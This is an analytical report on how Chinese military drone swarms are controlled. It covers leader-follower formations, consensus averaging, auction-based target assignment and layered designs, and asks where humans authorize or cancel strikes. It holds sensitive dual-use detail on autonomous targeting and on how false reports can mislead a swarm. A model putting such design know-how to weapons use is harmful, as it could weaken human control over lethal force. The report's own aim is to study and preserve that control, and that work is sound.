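Zhang and colleagues divide cooperation between a crewed lead aircraft and nearby drones into five levels. Their table covers several aspects of each level, but the two most relevant here are how the aircraft are connected to each other and what the drones can do on their own.

| Level | Crewed aircraft's connection to the drones | What the drones can do |
|---|---|---|
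| 1 | Exchanges data with them through a ground station | Follow a fully structured control scheme |
| 2 | Receives their data directly | Cope with uncertainty, diagnose faults and reconfigure |
| 3 | Controls their mission payload | Make decisions and replan tasks as the situation changes |
| 4 | Controls their flight during the mission | Interact and cooperate with other platforms |
| 5 | Controls their launch and recovery | Learn, and organize themselves as a swarm |

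The middle column closely matches the levels in NATO's Standard 4586, which covers how different control systems connect to drones, and the review cites a Chinese introduction to that standard. The levels measure how much technical access the crew has. At level 1, a pilot who wants to stop a drone has to go through the ground station. At level 2, the pilot can watch the drone's data directly but still can't command it. Direct control begins at level 3 with the payload, which could be a camera, a jammer or a weapon. The table doesn't show whether the payload includes weapons, but if it does, this is the first level at which the crew could release or withhold one directly. The "launch" at level 5 means launching the drone itself.

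The crew's access and the drones' own abilities both increase with each level. At the highest level, the pilot has the most complete technical control over drones that need the least direction. A pilot who can control everything might still leave nearly every decision to the swarm, so the scale doesn't measure human authority. It also doesn't match the Chinese scale of humans in, on and outside the loop.

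A pilot can't fly a fighter and also make every decision for its drones. If four drones each face a decision every 30 seconds, the pilot would have to make one every 7.5 seconds. Under "command by intervention", the drones handle most decisions and the pilot steps in on selected ones. If only a tenth of the decisions need the pilot, the interval grows to 75 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite several Chinese papers on this problem, including a 2015 paper on joint decisions with "limited intervention" and a 2018 paper that uses human factors engineering, the study of what people can reasonably do with a machine, to examine when to intervene and on which decisions.

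How much authority this leaves the pilot depends on two software settings. The first determines which decisions reach the pilot. If the software treats a strike on a previously approved type of target as routine, the pilot may not know about it beforehand. The second determines what the drone does when the pilot doesn't answer. If it waits, the pilot must still authorize the strike. If it proceeds after ten seconds, the pilot has only a right to cancel, and a pilot dodging a missile could easily miss the deadline. A system that attacks when its pilot doesn't answer wouldn't meet the Chinese definition of a human on the loop.

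The review contains little evidence that the PLA operates this way. Its table of test programs from 1993 to 2023 lists only American, British and Australian projects. Its references include press reports from 2021 and 2022 of Chinese drones guiding helicopters to attack. These reports suggest a simpler division of labor, in which the drone finds the target and the helicopter crew fires, as the J-16 crews did in the December 2023 exercise.

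### Where the strike steps fall

The table below shows where each of the five steps takes place for each kind of leader. Apart from how Liu and colleagues' motion-leader design handles tasks, most of the table is inferred from how the designs work, because the formation papers don't describe weapon release.

| Leader | Detect and identify | Assign | Authorize | Cancel | Person at the leading node? |
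|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or more motion leaders, or a chain | Any drone, or an operator who sees its data | A separate task allocator or the ground station | Outside the formation law; possibly the ground station | Ground station, directly or through relays | Not if the leaders are drones |
| Virtual leader | The same | The same | The same; the point itself can't authorize anything | Ground station, through the drones' radios | No |
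| Uncrewed mothership | Small drones detect, mothership identifies | Mothership | A distant commander, or the mothership's software | Mothership, or a commander through it | No |
| Crewed lead aircraft | Drones detect; software or the crew identifies | Software or the crew | The crew, if they hold that authority | The crew, if they can command the drones directly | Yes |

Whether a person or software made a decision is hardest to judge from outside when the mothership is uncrewed. It identifies and assigns targets with no one on board, and the same transmission to a drone could carry either a commander's approval or a decision made by the software. A crewed lead aircraft has someone on board who could have made the decision, though a pilot a few kilometers from the target may still have to ask a headquarters hundreds of kilometers away.

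### What hierarchy gains and risks

The first practical reason to use a hierarchy is that it saves radio capacity. A leader that broadcasts a 100-byte position message ten times a second uses 8 kilobits per second, whether five or fifty drones receive it. A hierarchy also reduces traffic to the ground. If 200 drones fly in groups of ten and only the 20 leaders send status reports, the ground station receives 32 kilobits per second instead of the 320 it would receive if every drone reported. But operators no longer receive regular reports from each armed follower and must rely on the leader's summary.

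The other main attraction of leader-follower formations is that a human commander can be nearby. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a signal from 20 kilometers away arrives 100 times stronger than one from an identical transmitter 200 kilometers away. An order to cancel from a crewed lead aircraft is therefore more likely to get through jamming than one sent directly from a distant base. But the crew has to fly close to the fighting to keep this advantage, and may be too busy protecting themselves to supervise the drones.

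If the ground station can reach the drones only through the leader, a cancellation has to cross two links. If each link works 95 percent of the time, independently of the other, both work about 90 percent of the time. A direct backup link to each drone would help but would also bring back some of the traffic that the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

An enemy has good reason to target a decision leader, because its loss can leave a whole group without new targets or cancellations, whereas losing a follower removes only one drone. A mothership is large, and a leader that transmits more than its followers may stand out to an enemy monitoring radio signals. Having several leaders limits the damage from losing one. Engineers can also program another drone to take over, but a decision leader's successor needs to know which strikes a human has already approved.

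*UAVs Formation Flight under Multiple Obstacle and Communication Constraints* (2023) describes leader-following as easy to implement and understand, but warns that a disturbed or failed leader disrupts its followers' movement. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, a leader can get stuck in a U-shaped obstacle when the pull of the destination and the push of the walls cancel out. Its followers would get no farther, because their positions are fixed relative to it. The researchers added a procedure that steers a trapped drone out along an arc.

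An error by a decision leader could be much worse. If a mothership labels a civilian truck as a missile launcher and sends the label to ten drones, all ten start with the same error, and none has independent evidence against the label unless it checks the target with its own camera. A correction would reach them just as quickly if someone notices the error in time and the mothership is still transmitting.

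Virtual leaders avoid some of these dangers in flight paths, since no single aircraft has to survive for the formation to hold. Targeting is harder to do without a decision leader, because the drones would have to arrive at the same target assignments on their own, even when they have seen different things and some of their messages have been lost.

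## Distributed control by consensus

Consensus control lets drones agree on one answer without a leader. Each drone repeatedly adjusts its own value toward those of its neighbors until all agree. The value might be a heading, a vehicle's position or the confidence that the vehicle is a radar. No drone collects everyone's data or hands out the result, so it is hard to identify which drone chose a target.

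### The consensus update

In every round, a drone adds up the differences between its neighbors' values and its own, then moves by a fixed fraction of the total:

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε · Σ (x_j(k) − x_i(k))

Here x_i(k) is the value of drone i in round k, the sum covers every neighbor j, and ε is the step size.

Suppose three drones estimate how far along a road a vehicle has stopped. Drone 1 estimates 100 meters, drone 2 estimates 130 and drone 3 estimates 160. They fly in a line, so drones 1 and 3 can each exchange messages only with drone 2. With a step of 0.25, drone 1 moves its estimate a quarter of the way toward drone 2's, from 100 to 107.5, and drone 3 lowers its estimate to 152.5. Drone 2 stays at 130 because one neighbor's estimate is 30 meters lower and the other's is 30 meters higher, so the adjustments cancel. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with drone 1 as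 a leader that never changes its estimate.

| Round | No leader | Drone 1 fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 130, 160 | 100, 130, 160 |
| 1 | 107.5, 130, 152.5 | 100, 130, 152.5 |
| 2 | 113.1, 130, 146.9 | 100, 128.1, 146.9 |
| 10 | 128.3, 130, 131.7 | 100, 112.9, 120.8 |
| 30 | 130, 130, 130 | 100, 101.7, 102.8 |

Without a leader, all three drones tend to 130, the mean of their starting values. *Security Protection in Cooperative Control of Multi-agent Systems* (2021) defines this result as average consensus. Drone 2 started at 130 only by coincidence. If drone 3 had started at 190, all three would have ended at 140, a value none of them had measured. With drone 1 as leader, all tend to drone 1's starting value of 100, even if the vehicle is really at 150. If the leader drops out partway, the others tend to the average of the values they hold at that point.

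The leader's value can come from a person. *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs and Implications for Decentralized Optimization* (2014) describes a "possibly human" agent who steers one vehicle while the rest match its velocity by watching their neighbors. One person can therefore direct the whole group even though every follower runs a distributed rule.

### Who has to hear whom

The drones can reach agreement only if a chain of working links connects every pair. If the link between drones 2 and 3 breaks at the start, drones 1 and 2 settle on 115 while drone 3 stays at 160, and neither group can detect the mismatch from its own values.

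Radio links don't always work in both directions. *Multi-Agent Distributed Coordination Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2015), a survey from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), explains that with one-way links, drones can reach consensus only if at least one of them can get information to all the others, directly or through relays. If only one drone can do this and it receives nothing from the others, the rest converge on its value. A drone with a working transmitter and a broken receiver can therefore become the leader without anyone appointing it. Wang and colleagues say more generally that the links and the protocol can turn an ordinary drone into a leader, and they treat leaderless and leader-follower consensus as having the same foundations.

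The drones can still converge when their links don't all work at once, as long as the links that appear within each successive interval of limited length together connect the swarm. For example, three drones would converge if drone 2 talked to drone 1 for one second, drone 3 for the next, and kept alternating.

Old data can also prevent agreement, depending on how the engineers write the rule. In one version, each drone compares its neighbor's delayed value with its own equally delayed value. The survey gives the longest delay this version can tolerate on a fixed network, which works out to about half a second for three drones in a line that correct at a rate of one per second. With a longer delay, the drones overcorrect and never settle. If each drone instead compares its neighbor's delayed value with its own current one, the swarm can tolerate any constant delay that is the same on every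 link, though it may take longer to agree.

### Agreement on motion

Most consensus papers about formations concern positions and velocities. A recent example is *Reference-Model-Guided Distributed MPC for UAV Swarm Formation Flying Under Switching Directed Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and Xidian University. Each drone compares its position relative to its neighbors with the intended one, and its velocity with a common velocity. It then computes a short-term path that avoids obstacles and the other drones. The drones send each other only their current states, and each predicts its neighbors' movements itself. In many earlier designs, drones send each other their predicted paths, which takes more radio capacity the further ahead they plan.

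The researchers flew three drones through dense obstacles in wind, without GPS or an external tracking system. This is a convincing test of distributed flight, although it provides little evidence of how two hundred drones would perform. Someone has to set the spacing and common velocity beforehand. The drones work out how to hold the formation at that velocity, but they don't jointly decide where to go.

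### Agreement on what is there

Drones can also use consensus to build a shared picture of the battlefield, which brings the method closer to targeting. In *UAV Swarm Cooperative Situation Perception Consensus Evaluation* (2019), Gao, Li and Liu of NUDT's electronic warfare college in Hefei proposed a way to measure how consistent the drones' pictures are with one another. They argue that this consistency affects the swarm's joint decisions and that earlier research had concentrated on fusing sensor data instead. Consistent pictures can still be wrong, for example if every drone mistakes the same bus for a radar vehicle.

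Averaging can also hide differences between the drones' estimates that a commander would want to know about. Suppose two drones estimate a 90 percent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher, while a third, which has a better view, estimates 30 percent. Average consensus brings all three to 70 percent. If the software treats anything above 65 percent as a launcher, all three drones will label the vehicle a launcher. An operator who sees only "launcher, 70 percent" can't tell that the drone with the best view gave a much lower estimate. The designers could avoid this by sending the original estimates along with the average, though this would increase radio traffic.

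Drones can also distribute the identification step among themselves. *Dynamic Task Assignment of Multiple Heterogeneous Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Based on Consensus*, by Wu, Lu and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University, assigns reconnaissance and confirmation tasks this way, using Bayesian estimation to handle uncertainty. Agreeing on which drone should take a second look is very different from agreeing on which should attack, even though similar algorithms can produce both agreements.

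### False reports

An enemy can influence a swarm through its shared picture without taking over the command link. In the simplest case, a compromised drone that keeps reporting 100 and ignores its neighbors has the same effect as the leader fixed at 100 in the table above, and so does a drone whose sensor is stuck at 100. The basic update treats both drones like a legitimate leader, so the other drones would all move toward the false value while following their instructions correctly.

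Two papers from 2026 examine a related problem in which drones imitate their neighbors' reports. All the researchers work at civilian institutions in China (Beijing Jiaotong University, Fujian Normal University, Southeast University, Purple Mountain Laboratories and the national computer emergency response center). The intended uses include disaster rescue, air traffic supervision and border surveillance.

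The August paper, *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models drones that each report whether something, such as a target, is present. Honest drones sometimes copy a neighbor, so one that saw correctly can start reporting the opposite and then mislead others. In this model, false reports can win over the majority of honest drones only if the compromised drones falsify more than half of what they send. That threshold doesn't depend on how many drones the attacker controls. The researchers state that their results apply to imitation and do not cover consensus by averaging, so the threshold may not hold for the update rule above.

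The second paper, *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026), simulated networks of 300 to 500 drones with ten neighbors each. Under a strong attack, the share of honest drones misled rose quickly to about 60 percent. Standard methods of combining the drones' reports then failed almost completely because they assume that honest drones make independent mistakes at a fixed rate. The researchers' method predicts how many honest drones the attack has misled so far and weights the reports accordingly. Its accuracy stayed close to 100 percent except under the most extreme attacks, and in the August paper it remained above 99 percent when the method's assumed parameters were off by as much as 20 percent.

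This defense depends on a fusion center that receives a report from every drone, which brings back a central node with the radio load and vulnerability that distributed control was supposed to avoid. A swarm without such a center would need another defense, such as having each drone discard the most extreme values it receives. That works only if the drone has enough uncompromised neighbors, and drone 1 in the example has only one neighbor. Human approval does not correct a false picture either, since a commander who carefully checks a target list against it may still authorize the wrong strike.

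### Agreement on who attacks what

Drones usually assign targets by auction, because a choice between drone 3 and drone 7 can't be averaged. Each drone calculates a bid for each target, and the drones compare bids with their neighbors and keep the highest. Outbid drones try for other targets. *Decentralized Multi-agent Task Planning for Heterogeneous UAV Swarm* (Jia et al., 2020) describes the widely used consensus-based bundle algorithm as having two parts, one in which drones bid on tasks and a consensus procedure that resolves conflicts.

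*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of how drones calculate their bids. The work is Australian, so it helps explain the method but isn't evidence of what the PLA does. All the drones share a list of targets, each with a value reflecting its strategic importance, but each drone knows only its own weapons, their cost and their chance of destroying each target. A drone's bid is its marginal return, the amount by which its attack would reduce the expected value of the surviving targets, minus the cost of the weapon.

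Suppose a radar on the list has a value of 100 and a truck has a value of 50. Drone A has a 60 percent chance of destroying either, drone B has a 50 percent chance, and the weapons cost nothing. A bids 60 for the radar and wins it against B's bid of 50. The radar's expected remaining value is now 40, so B would gain only 20 by attacking it too. B takes the truck instead because its expected gain there is 25.

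If the list had valued the truck at 30, B's gain from attacking it would have been 15, and both drones would have attacked the radar. Whoever set the truck's value in advance therefore helped choose the targets, as the designer of a central planner does. Similarly, if the truck were still valued at 50 but each weapon cost 30, no attack would be worthwhile for B, and it would keep its weapon.

Chinese researchers have published several versions for combat:

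- At Beihang University, Chen, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Target Assignment in the Multi-UAV Combat Based on Distributed Compensation Auction Algorithm*, have the drones estimate one another's states by consensus and then bid for targets, using a matrix that lists the benefit of each pairing. In simulation, the drones completed the assignment with information from their neighbors alone.
- Li, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Coalition Task Allocation of Heterogeneous Multiple Agents*, extend the bundle algorithm to groups of search drones and attack drones on a joint mission against ground targets. Three of the four work at the Naval Aviation University and the fourth belongs to a PLA unit. The lead author, Li Xiangmin, specializes in fire command and control.
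- *Cooperative Combat Coalition Formation of Heterogeneous UAV Swarm* divides the process into target selection, consensus, and the updating of information. The drones carry out each stage from the bottom up, guided by a benefit function for the whole swarm, and complete a cooperative strike in simulation.

The last of these is the most explicit about giving target selection to the drones. None of its three stages is human approval, though a commander could still approve the result before the drones act on it. The naval paper's researchers work inside the PLA, and the lead author's field is close to the question of who orders weapons to fire. This makes the paper harder to dismiss as civilian research that uses military vocabulary, though it is still a technical paper and not doctrine.

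Auctions are harder to run in larger swarms because the number of messages grows with the number of drones and tasks. In *Distributed Task Allocation Method for Scalable Heterogeneous Swarm*, another Beihang group, Cao, Lü and colleagues (2026), first have the drones sort themselves into clusters by task requirements. They then match drones to tasks within each cluster using the Hungarian method, a standard procedure for finding the best one-to-one pairing. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* also uses two levels, with groups of combat units bidding for tasks first, then the units within each group. It is meant for battles in which the normal command structure may have broken down.

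Auctions depend on connectivity as much as averaging does. In *CC-OPI*, Liu and Zhang (2026) simulated rescue missions in which drones could communicate over only 250 meters. They point out that isolated groups working from old information may claim the same task or leave an urgent one undone. When the groups reconnect, the usual rules compare only current bids and ignore how far a drone has already flown, so drones can keep swapping tasks. Their algorithm favors keeping drones near their own areas and protects actions already under way. It completed about 80 percent of the tasks, around 20 percentage points more than methods that settle the whole plan before takeoff, but it needed more messages. In a strike, two isolated groups that claimed the same task could attack a target twice when a commander had approved only one attack.

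### Emergent coordination

In emergent coordination, the last of Scharre's four models, drones only react to what they observe and don't negotiate. Particles in a well-known model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek all move at the same speed and repeatedly turn toward the average direction of those nearby. After a while, most travel the same way.

Consensus control overlaps with flocking. Wang and colleagues treat Vicsek's flocking model as the beginning of consensus research, because turning toward the neighbors' average direction is a consensus update on heading. The important difference for targeting is whether the drones produce an explicit assignment. After an auction, each drone holds a list showing which drone will attack which target, and an operator can read it. Drones that only keep their distance, match headings and steer toward radar signals might converge on the same air-defense site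 without any message or list naming it. An investigator could then reconstruct what happened only from the rules and each drone's sensor records.

Designers can add a little emergent behavior to a negotiating swarm. Liu and Zhang do this by assigning distant tasks a lower value, so that drones tend to divide up the area even when they can't communicate. In an armed swarm, a similar rule would influence which drone attacks without requiring agreement among the drones.

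### Where the authority sits

In a swarm with no commanding node, targeting authority could lie in the operator's mission order, the designers' scoring rule or the drones' joint computation. One way to test this is to change each in turn and see whether the targets change.

The swarm's choice of targets depends on the mission order, the scoring rule and the drones' joint computation. If the order excludes trucks, no drone bids for the truck. Lowering the truck's value from 50 to 30 also spared it. The truck is also spared if drone A crashes before the auction, because drone B then bids for the radar, even though the order and the scoring rule have not changed. A broken link or a late message could have a similar effect. The operator and the designers can therefore know all the rules and still be unable to predict which targets the swarm will choose.

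People give the drones limits and priorities, which the drones then apply to circumstances those people couldn't fully foresee. The drones can't refuse a target or decide that the scoring rule has stopped making sense, so their joint computation isn't an authority in its own right. If no one has to approve the result, the authority to strike lies with whoever issued the mission order and accepted the scoring rule, and they exercised it before anyone knew what the swarm would find.

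A broader order leaves more decisions to the scoring rule. If the order names one radar, the rule determines only which drone is assigned to it, but if the order is to "suppress air defenses", the rule also determines most of the targeting. According to DroneXL, the operator of the January 2026 swarm commanded effects, so those orders may have been of the broader kind. A commander who gives a broad order needs to understand the scoring rule to know what the order permits.

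### Approving or cancelling a joint choice

Chen and Stewart, who described the Chinese scale of human roles for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, think that consensus can still support decisions with a human on the loop. The way auctions work supports their view, because an operator can reject a target without knowing which node chose it. Once the drones have agreed, they all hold the same list, so an operator in contact with just one of them can read the whole plan.

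Timing is the harder problem because no drone has a view of the entire network, so none can determine from its own list that the bidding is over. An operator might approve a plan that changes a second later because a better bid arrives from the far side of the swarm. The software could run a set number of rounds of bidding, freeze the list and attach the operator's approval to that version.

When new targets appear, the approved plan may need to change. Li and colleagues compare three strategies: leave existing assignments alone, recompute all of them, or recompute some. They treat the choice as a planning problem, but it also affects human control. If existing assignments stay the same, the operator's approval still covers them, and only the new targets need a decision. A full recalculation could give every drone a different target, so the earlier approval should lapse, because carrying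 it over automatically would in effect approve any assignments the swarm might produce.

The drones should relay a commander's authorization to attack unchanged, ideally with a digital signature that each of them can check. They must not average it. If one drone holds a "yes" (1) and three hold a "no" (0), the average is 0.25, which is meaningless as an order. The commander therefore has the same role as the leader in the numerical example, supplying a value that the rest of the network can copy but can't alter. The drones can still agree among themselves on everything else.

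Recalling a drone may not stop a strike, because an auction tends to reassign unclaimed targets. If an operator recalls drone B from the truck, the other drones may treat the truck as unclaimed, and the next-highest bidder will take it. To spare the truck, the operator has to cancel the target, so that no drone can bid for it again. A lock like the one Liu and Zhang use to protect a drone's final approach from late bids could also block a cancellation. It prevents wasted flights in a rescue, but in an attack it would need an exception for human orders.

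A cancelled target can also reappear if drones that were out of contact when the order went out return and pass on their old target list. Liu and Zhang number each update so that drones can tell newer information from older, which prevents a finished task from reappearing. The same method would let a cancellation override an earlier approval once the drones are back in contact, provided the isolated drones haven't already attacked.

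## Layered designs that combine the three

Liu and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology combined centralized, leader-follower and consensus control in the largest flight they reported. A ground station sent 21 aircraft their mission. Six flew as leaders and coordinated their speeds with one another, while the other fifteen kept positions relative to the leaders. Their paper dates from December 2019, so it may not describe what the university flies today. It is probably still the most detailed public account of a Chinese swarm's control system, tracing an order from the operator's screen to the aircraft's rudder.

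### The path of an order

Each aircraft carries two computers. A small one with a real-time operating system keeps the aircraft steady, because attitude corrections can't wait for other programs to finish. A faster one runs Linux and handles recognition, planning and negotiation with the other aircraft. Of the system's five layers, low-level control runs on the small computer, and high-level control and coordination run on the faster one.

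Suppose an operator orders the swarm to track vehicles in a certain area. The order then goes through these steps:

1. The ground station transmits the order, and a module called the "commander" handles it on board. The commander is software, not a person. It monitors the other modules, keeps track of the aircraft's current mode, and allows or blocks actions depending on that mode and the mission.
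2. The commander sorts orders by type. It passes a tracking or formation order on for mission planning, but sends an order to load a stored route to the storage module.
3. A task allocator for tracking missions groups the aircraft that the mission needs and that can communicate. It breaks the mission into tasks using a preset configuration, distributes the tasks within the group, and reallocates them if they conflict.
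4. A planner on each aircraft works out a route to the area and across it. The order specifies an area, not a precise location, because the vehicles may be moving.
5. The guidance software turns the route into a heading, speed and height. The small computer turns those into movements of the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder.

In this "fully distributed" system, the operator supplies only the type of mission and the area, and each aircraft works out how to carry out the mission. The system has no module for choosing missions. The engineers criticize an earlier system, Telekyb, for planning missions on the ground, which limits how many aircraft it can handle.

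The swarm uses three radio channels. A long-range channel carries commands, positions and negotiations, a second carries images and video, and a third lets a pilot control an individual aircraft manually. The engineers included manual control to protect aircraft in an accident, and the swarm can fly autonomously without it.

In an armed version, an operator would receive video of a target over one channel and send orders over another. If only the video failed, the operator could still order a strike but couldn't check the target first. If only the command channel failed, the operator might see a strike going ahead and be unable to stop it. Steering a drone away from its target under manual control would be a crude way to cancel a strike, and a pilot could do this for only one drone at a time.

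### What the university tested

The engineers flew their tests over five square kilometers. The 21 aircraft formed three groups of seven, each with two leaders and five followers flying in two lines. The leaders followed planned paths and had to reach certain waypoints at the same time. A leader-follower control law guided the followers to their places. To change the formation's shape, the leaders replanned their paths and the followers received new positions relative to them.

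On average, the aircraft were around 10 meters from their intended positions, or about half a second of flight at cruising speed. This mean error, taken over all the aircraft and the whole flight, stayed near 10 meters in flights of 3, 7, 10, 14 and 21 aircraft, which is good evidence that the method works up to that size. Individual errors could still have been large, because the mean would also be 10 meters if twenty aircraft were 5 meters out of place and one was 110 meters out. The engineers acknowledge that flying more aircraft depends heavily on the radio network, which the paper does not cover.

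The swarm's 21 aircraft took off one after another, on average 5.25 seconds apart, and were all in the air after 110 seconds. An earlier American experiment with up to 50 fixed-wing drones needed 33.5 seconds per launch. At that rate, launching 200 aircraft would take almost two hours, longer than the Chinese aircraft's nominal endurance of one hour. At the university's rate, it would take about 18 minutes. Landing was slower, at about 22 seconds per aircraft, so 200 would need more than an hour, though a swarm of munitions wouldn't have to land.

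The target-tracking test used only three aircraft. Each searched with its own camera, and once they had found the target, they combined their data to estimate its path. They then circled it at a radius of 100 meters, spaced 120 degrees apart, or about 173 meters from each other. The engineers wanted several viewing angles because a building can hide the target from one aircraft, as one did during the test.

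This experiment tested recognition and tracking in actual flight, but the paper gives no error rate for the recognition software. The task allocator had little to decide with only three aircraft and one target, so the test doesn't show how well 21 aircraft would divide ten vehicles among themselves, which is the problem an armed swarm would face at the assignment step.

### When the drone is the weapon

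Liu and colleagues suggest search and rescue, forest fire control, surveillance and mapping as future missions. To drop a bomb, their aircraft would need another module to release it. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, needs only a different flight path. The university's software already switches between guidance methods for following a path, holding formation and circling a target, and engineers can add others. A munition built this way could find and circle a vehicle as the test aircraft did, then switch to a method that flies it into the vehicle. Authorizing a strike would mean permitting that switch.

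Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026) review the technology for loitering-munition swarms in *巡飞集群作战系统关键技术综述* and divide it similarly into perception, task planning and decision, guidance, and networking. Zou works at the Xi'an Modern Control Technology Research Institute. The review treats limited computing power and weak communications as normal combat conditions for these swarms, and both are reasons to move more of the work on board.

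The Beihang architecture, which Dong, Yu and colleagues presented in *集群系统智能协同IOODA技术体系架构与关键技术* (online September 2024, print 2025), also gives guidance a large role. IOODA adds interaction to the usual cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The architecture's five functions are interaction, perception, cognition, decision and execution. Each machine exchanges information with a limited number of neighbors, and these local exchanges are supposed to produce the swarm's complex behavior. Beihang's 2019 design has the same exchanges but keeps them in a separate coordination layer.

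In the Beihang design, execution means cooperative guidance and control. Roughly the last 80 of the article's 261 references cover ways to guide missiles and other flight vehicles. One is a 2023 study by Yu, Dong and others of consensus on impact time. In such a method, each missile estimates its remaining flight time and compares the estimate with its neighbors'. If three missiles have 20, 22 and 24 seconds left, the first two can take longer paths so that all three arrive together.

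The missiles use consensus to agree on when to hit a target that has already been chosen. When they arrive together, an order to cancel the strike has to reach all of them before the moment of impact, whereas with separate arrivals a commander who notices a mistake after the first impact may have time to stop the others.

Another paper on the list, from 2023, pairs a leader with followers that have no seeker, the sensor a missile uses to find its target. The followers would have to rely on the leader for the target's position and could not check whether the leader had identified the target correctly. The design uses leader-follower control in the last stage of a strike, within an architecture that emphasizes exchanges among neighbors.

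Beihang's five functions don't include human approval, but its researchers may take the operator for granted. One of them, Lü Jinhu, also co-wrote a review of crewed aircraft working with drones. *有人/无人机智能协同: 机遇与挑战* (Lü, Ran and colleagues, 2024) notes that people at ground stations still do most of the controlling and that some drones need two or more operators.

### Central plans and local decisions

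A Chinese standard now recommends combining centralized and distributed control. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (2025) issued *无人系统协同感知、决策与控制 总体架构* (T/CICC 02002-2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the same day. The standard sets out an architecture for cooperating drones, ground vehicles and boats, and calls for "centralized global optimization plus distributed autonomous decision-making". A center would work out the best overall plan, and the machines would make their own decisions within it.

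The institute is a learned society, so under China's Standardization Law its members can agree to use its standards and anyone else may adopt them voluntarily. No drone maker has to follow this standard unless a contract or regulation requires it, and separate rules govern military standards. Eleven organizations drafted it, including Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, but no PLA unit took part. Dong, the lead author of the Beihang design, is the institute's deputy secretary-general according to his university page, but neither he nor Beihang is listed as a drafter. The standard is therefore evidence of what a group of Chinese engineers considers good design, not of PLA policy.

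Its purpose is partly civilian. Its examples of equipment that a machine might carry include robotic arms and release devices but no weapons, and T/CICC 02008-2025, the companion standard on testing, cites national standards for small civil drones. But the architecture also requires software to predict an enemy's intentions, and it includes an evaluation of how well the system understands the enemy's capabilities on a battlefield. *智能无人集群系统跨域协同技术研究现状与展望* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a review co-written by the first listed drafter, Wen Guanghui, calls unmanned swarms an important part of China's new combat forces and also mentions their use in power grids and logistics.

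The standard's list of components places people in a command and control center, which manages the overall mission, makes decisions and controls cooperation, and at a terminal, where operators can monitor the machines, give orders, intervene and receive warnings. The standard requires a means of intervention but doesn't require anyone to approve an action beforehand, so a system could meet it with a human in, on or outside the loop.

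Software carries out most of the steps between the order and the action. After receiving instructions from above, it ranks targets by the situation, their value and the system's capabilities. It then divides the mission into tasks, generates several plans and improves them. No clause provides for a person to choose among the plans. A later clause requires the machines to trigger mission actions strictly according to the planned timeline. If the action were releasing a weapon, a drone that followed this clause literally would release it at the planned time unless someone intervened.

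The table compares where Liu and colleagues and T/CICC 02002-2025 place the five steps of a strike. Neither source describes a strike itself, so the entries for authorization and cancellation show only the nearest equivalents.

| Step | Liu and colleagues | T/CICC 02002-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Camera and software on each aircraft | Sensors on the machines, with software that combines their data |
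| Identify | Onboard recognition; the ground station highlights results for operators | Software classifies the target, assesses the threat and infers intentions |
| Assign | Task allocators on the aircraft decide which aircraft tracks which target | Software ranks targets and allocates tasks |
| Authorize | No step; the nearest equivalent is the mission order | No clause; the command center makes decisions in general |
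| Cancel | No specific command; a new mission order or manual control might work | Operators can intervene through the terminal |

The standard's clauses on modes deal with network conditions, not the human role. A machine that loses its connection must be able to carry out preset tasks on its own, using stored knowledge and its own sensors. The clauses don't distinguish between preset reconnaissance tasks and preset strikes. When communications are patchy, the machines should cooperate in a degraded mode based on local information, preset rules or negotiation, then synchronize quickly once the links recover.

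The performance measures also largely leave out operators. They include how often the machines recognize targets and how quickly they replan, but not how quickly a person can stop an action. A manufacturer could score well on every measure with a terminal that takes too long to use. The standard is more helpful in requiring that important control commands still get through during a cyberattack. A cancellation would presumably count as important, though the standard doesn't list which commands do.

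### Leaders chosen by their place in the swarm

A November 2025 design from Shanghai Jiao Tong University applies layering to much larger swarms. In *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated between 520 and 1,000 drones. The drones divide into clusters, each of which flies as one formation. Inside a formation, the drones follow a leader, as pigeons do. The formations coordinate with one another like starlings, each responding to at most five neighboring formations.

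Each cluster has a head, which manages the network, and a leader, which sets the formation's velocity. The drone with the most direct radio neighbors among all drones within two hops becomes the head, and the drone farthest forward becomes the leader. The head then ranks each follower by its number of hops from the leader, up to a maximum of four. Followers match the average velocity of nearby higher-ranking drones. The head can also replace a leader that is damaged or no longer the best placed.

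Cluster heads communicate with one another over a channel with a range of 1,000 meters, while ordinary drones use one with a range of 200 meters. The drones put flight information into the messages that maintain the network, so they don't need separate control messages. In the simulations, this cut network traffic by an average of 70.5 percent compared with another existing cluster-based protocol, but it also slows control. The drones send most of these messages every two seconds, so a change of velocity could take about eight seconds to reach a follower four hops from the leader. At the simulated top speed of 20 meters per second, that follower would fly 160 meters in that time.

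Neither the head nor the leader is a decision leader, judging by their messages, which carry positions, velocities, identities and ranks but no targets or tasks. The simulation also has no ground station or weapons, and it treats each drone as a point moving on a flat map. It provides evidence about radio traffic and formation flight at a much larger scale than the university's field tests, but not about who orders a strike.

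If engineers added targeting to this design, the cluster head might be a poor place to put it. The head already has a list of members and a fast way to reach them, but the drones choose it for its radio links, not for its view of the target or its contact with a commander. The head can also change. When two heads come within two hops of each other, the one with fewer neighbors has to step down, and its members may join another cluster. A commander's approval addressed to "the head of cluster 12" could therefore arrive after another drone had taken over or the cluster had disappeared. An approval that names the target and the attacking drone would avoid this problem.

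### Where an approval step could go

In a layered design, an order passes through a known series of modules, so an approval step can go in only a few places. If the 2019 system carried weapons, its designers could require approval at any of these points:

- In the mission order, the operator could authorize attacks on a type of vehicle throughout an area.
- After task allocation, the operator could approve a list of drones and targets.
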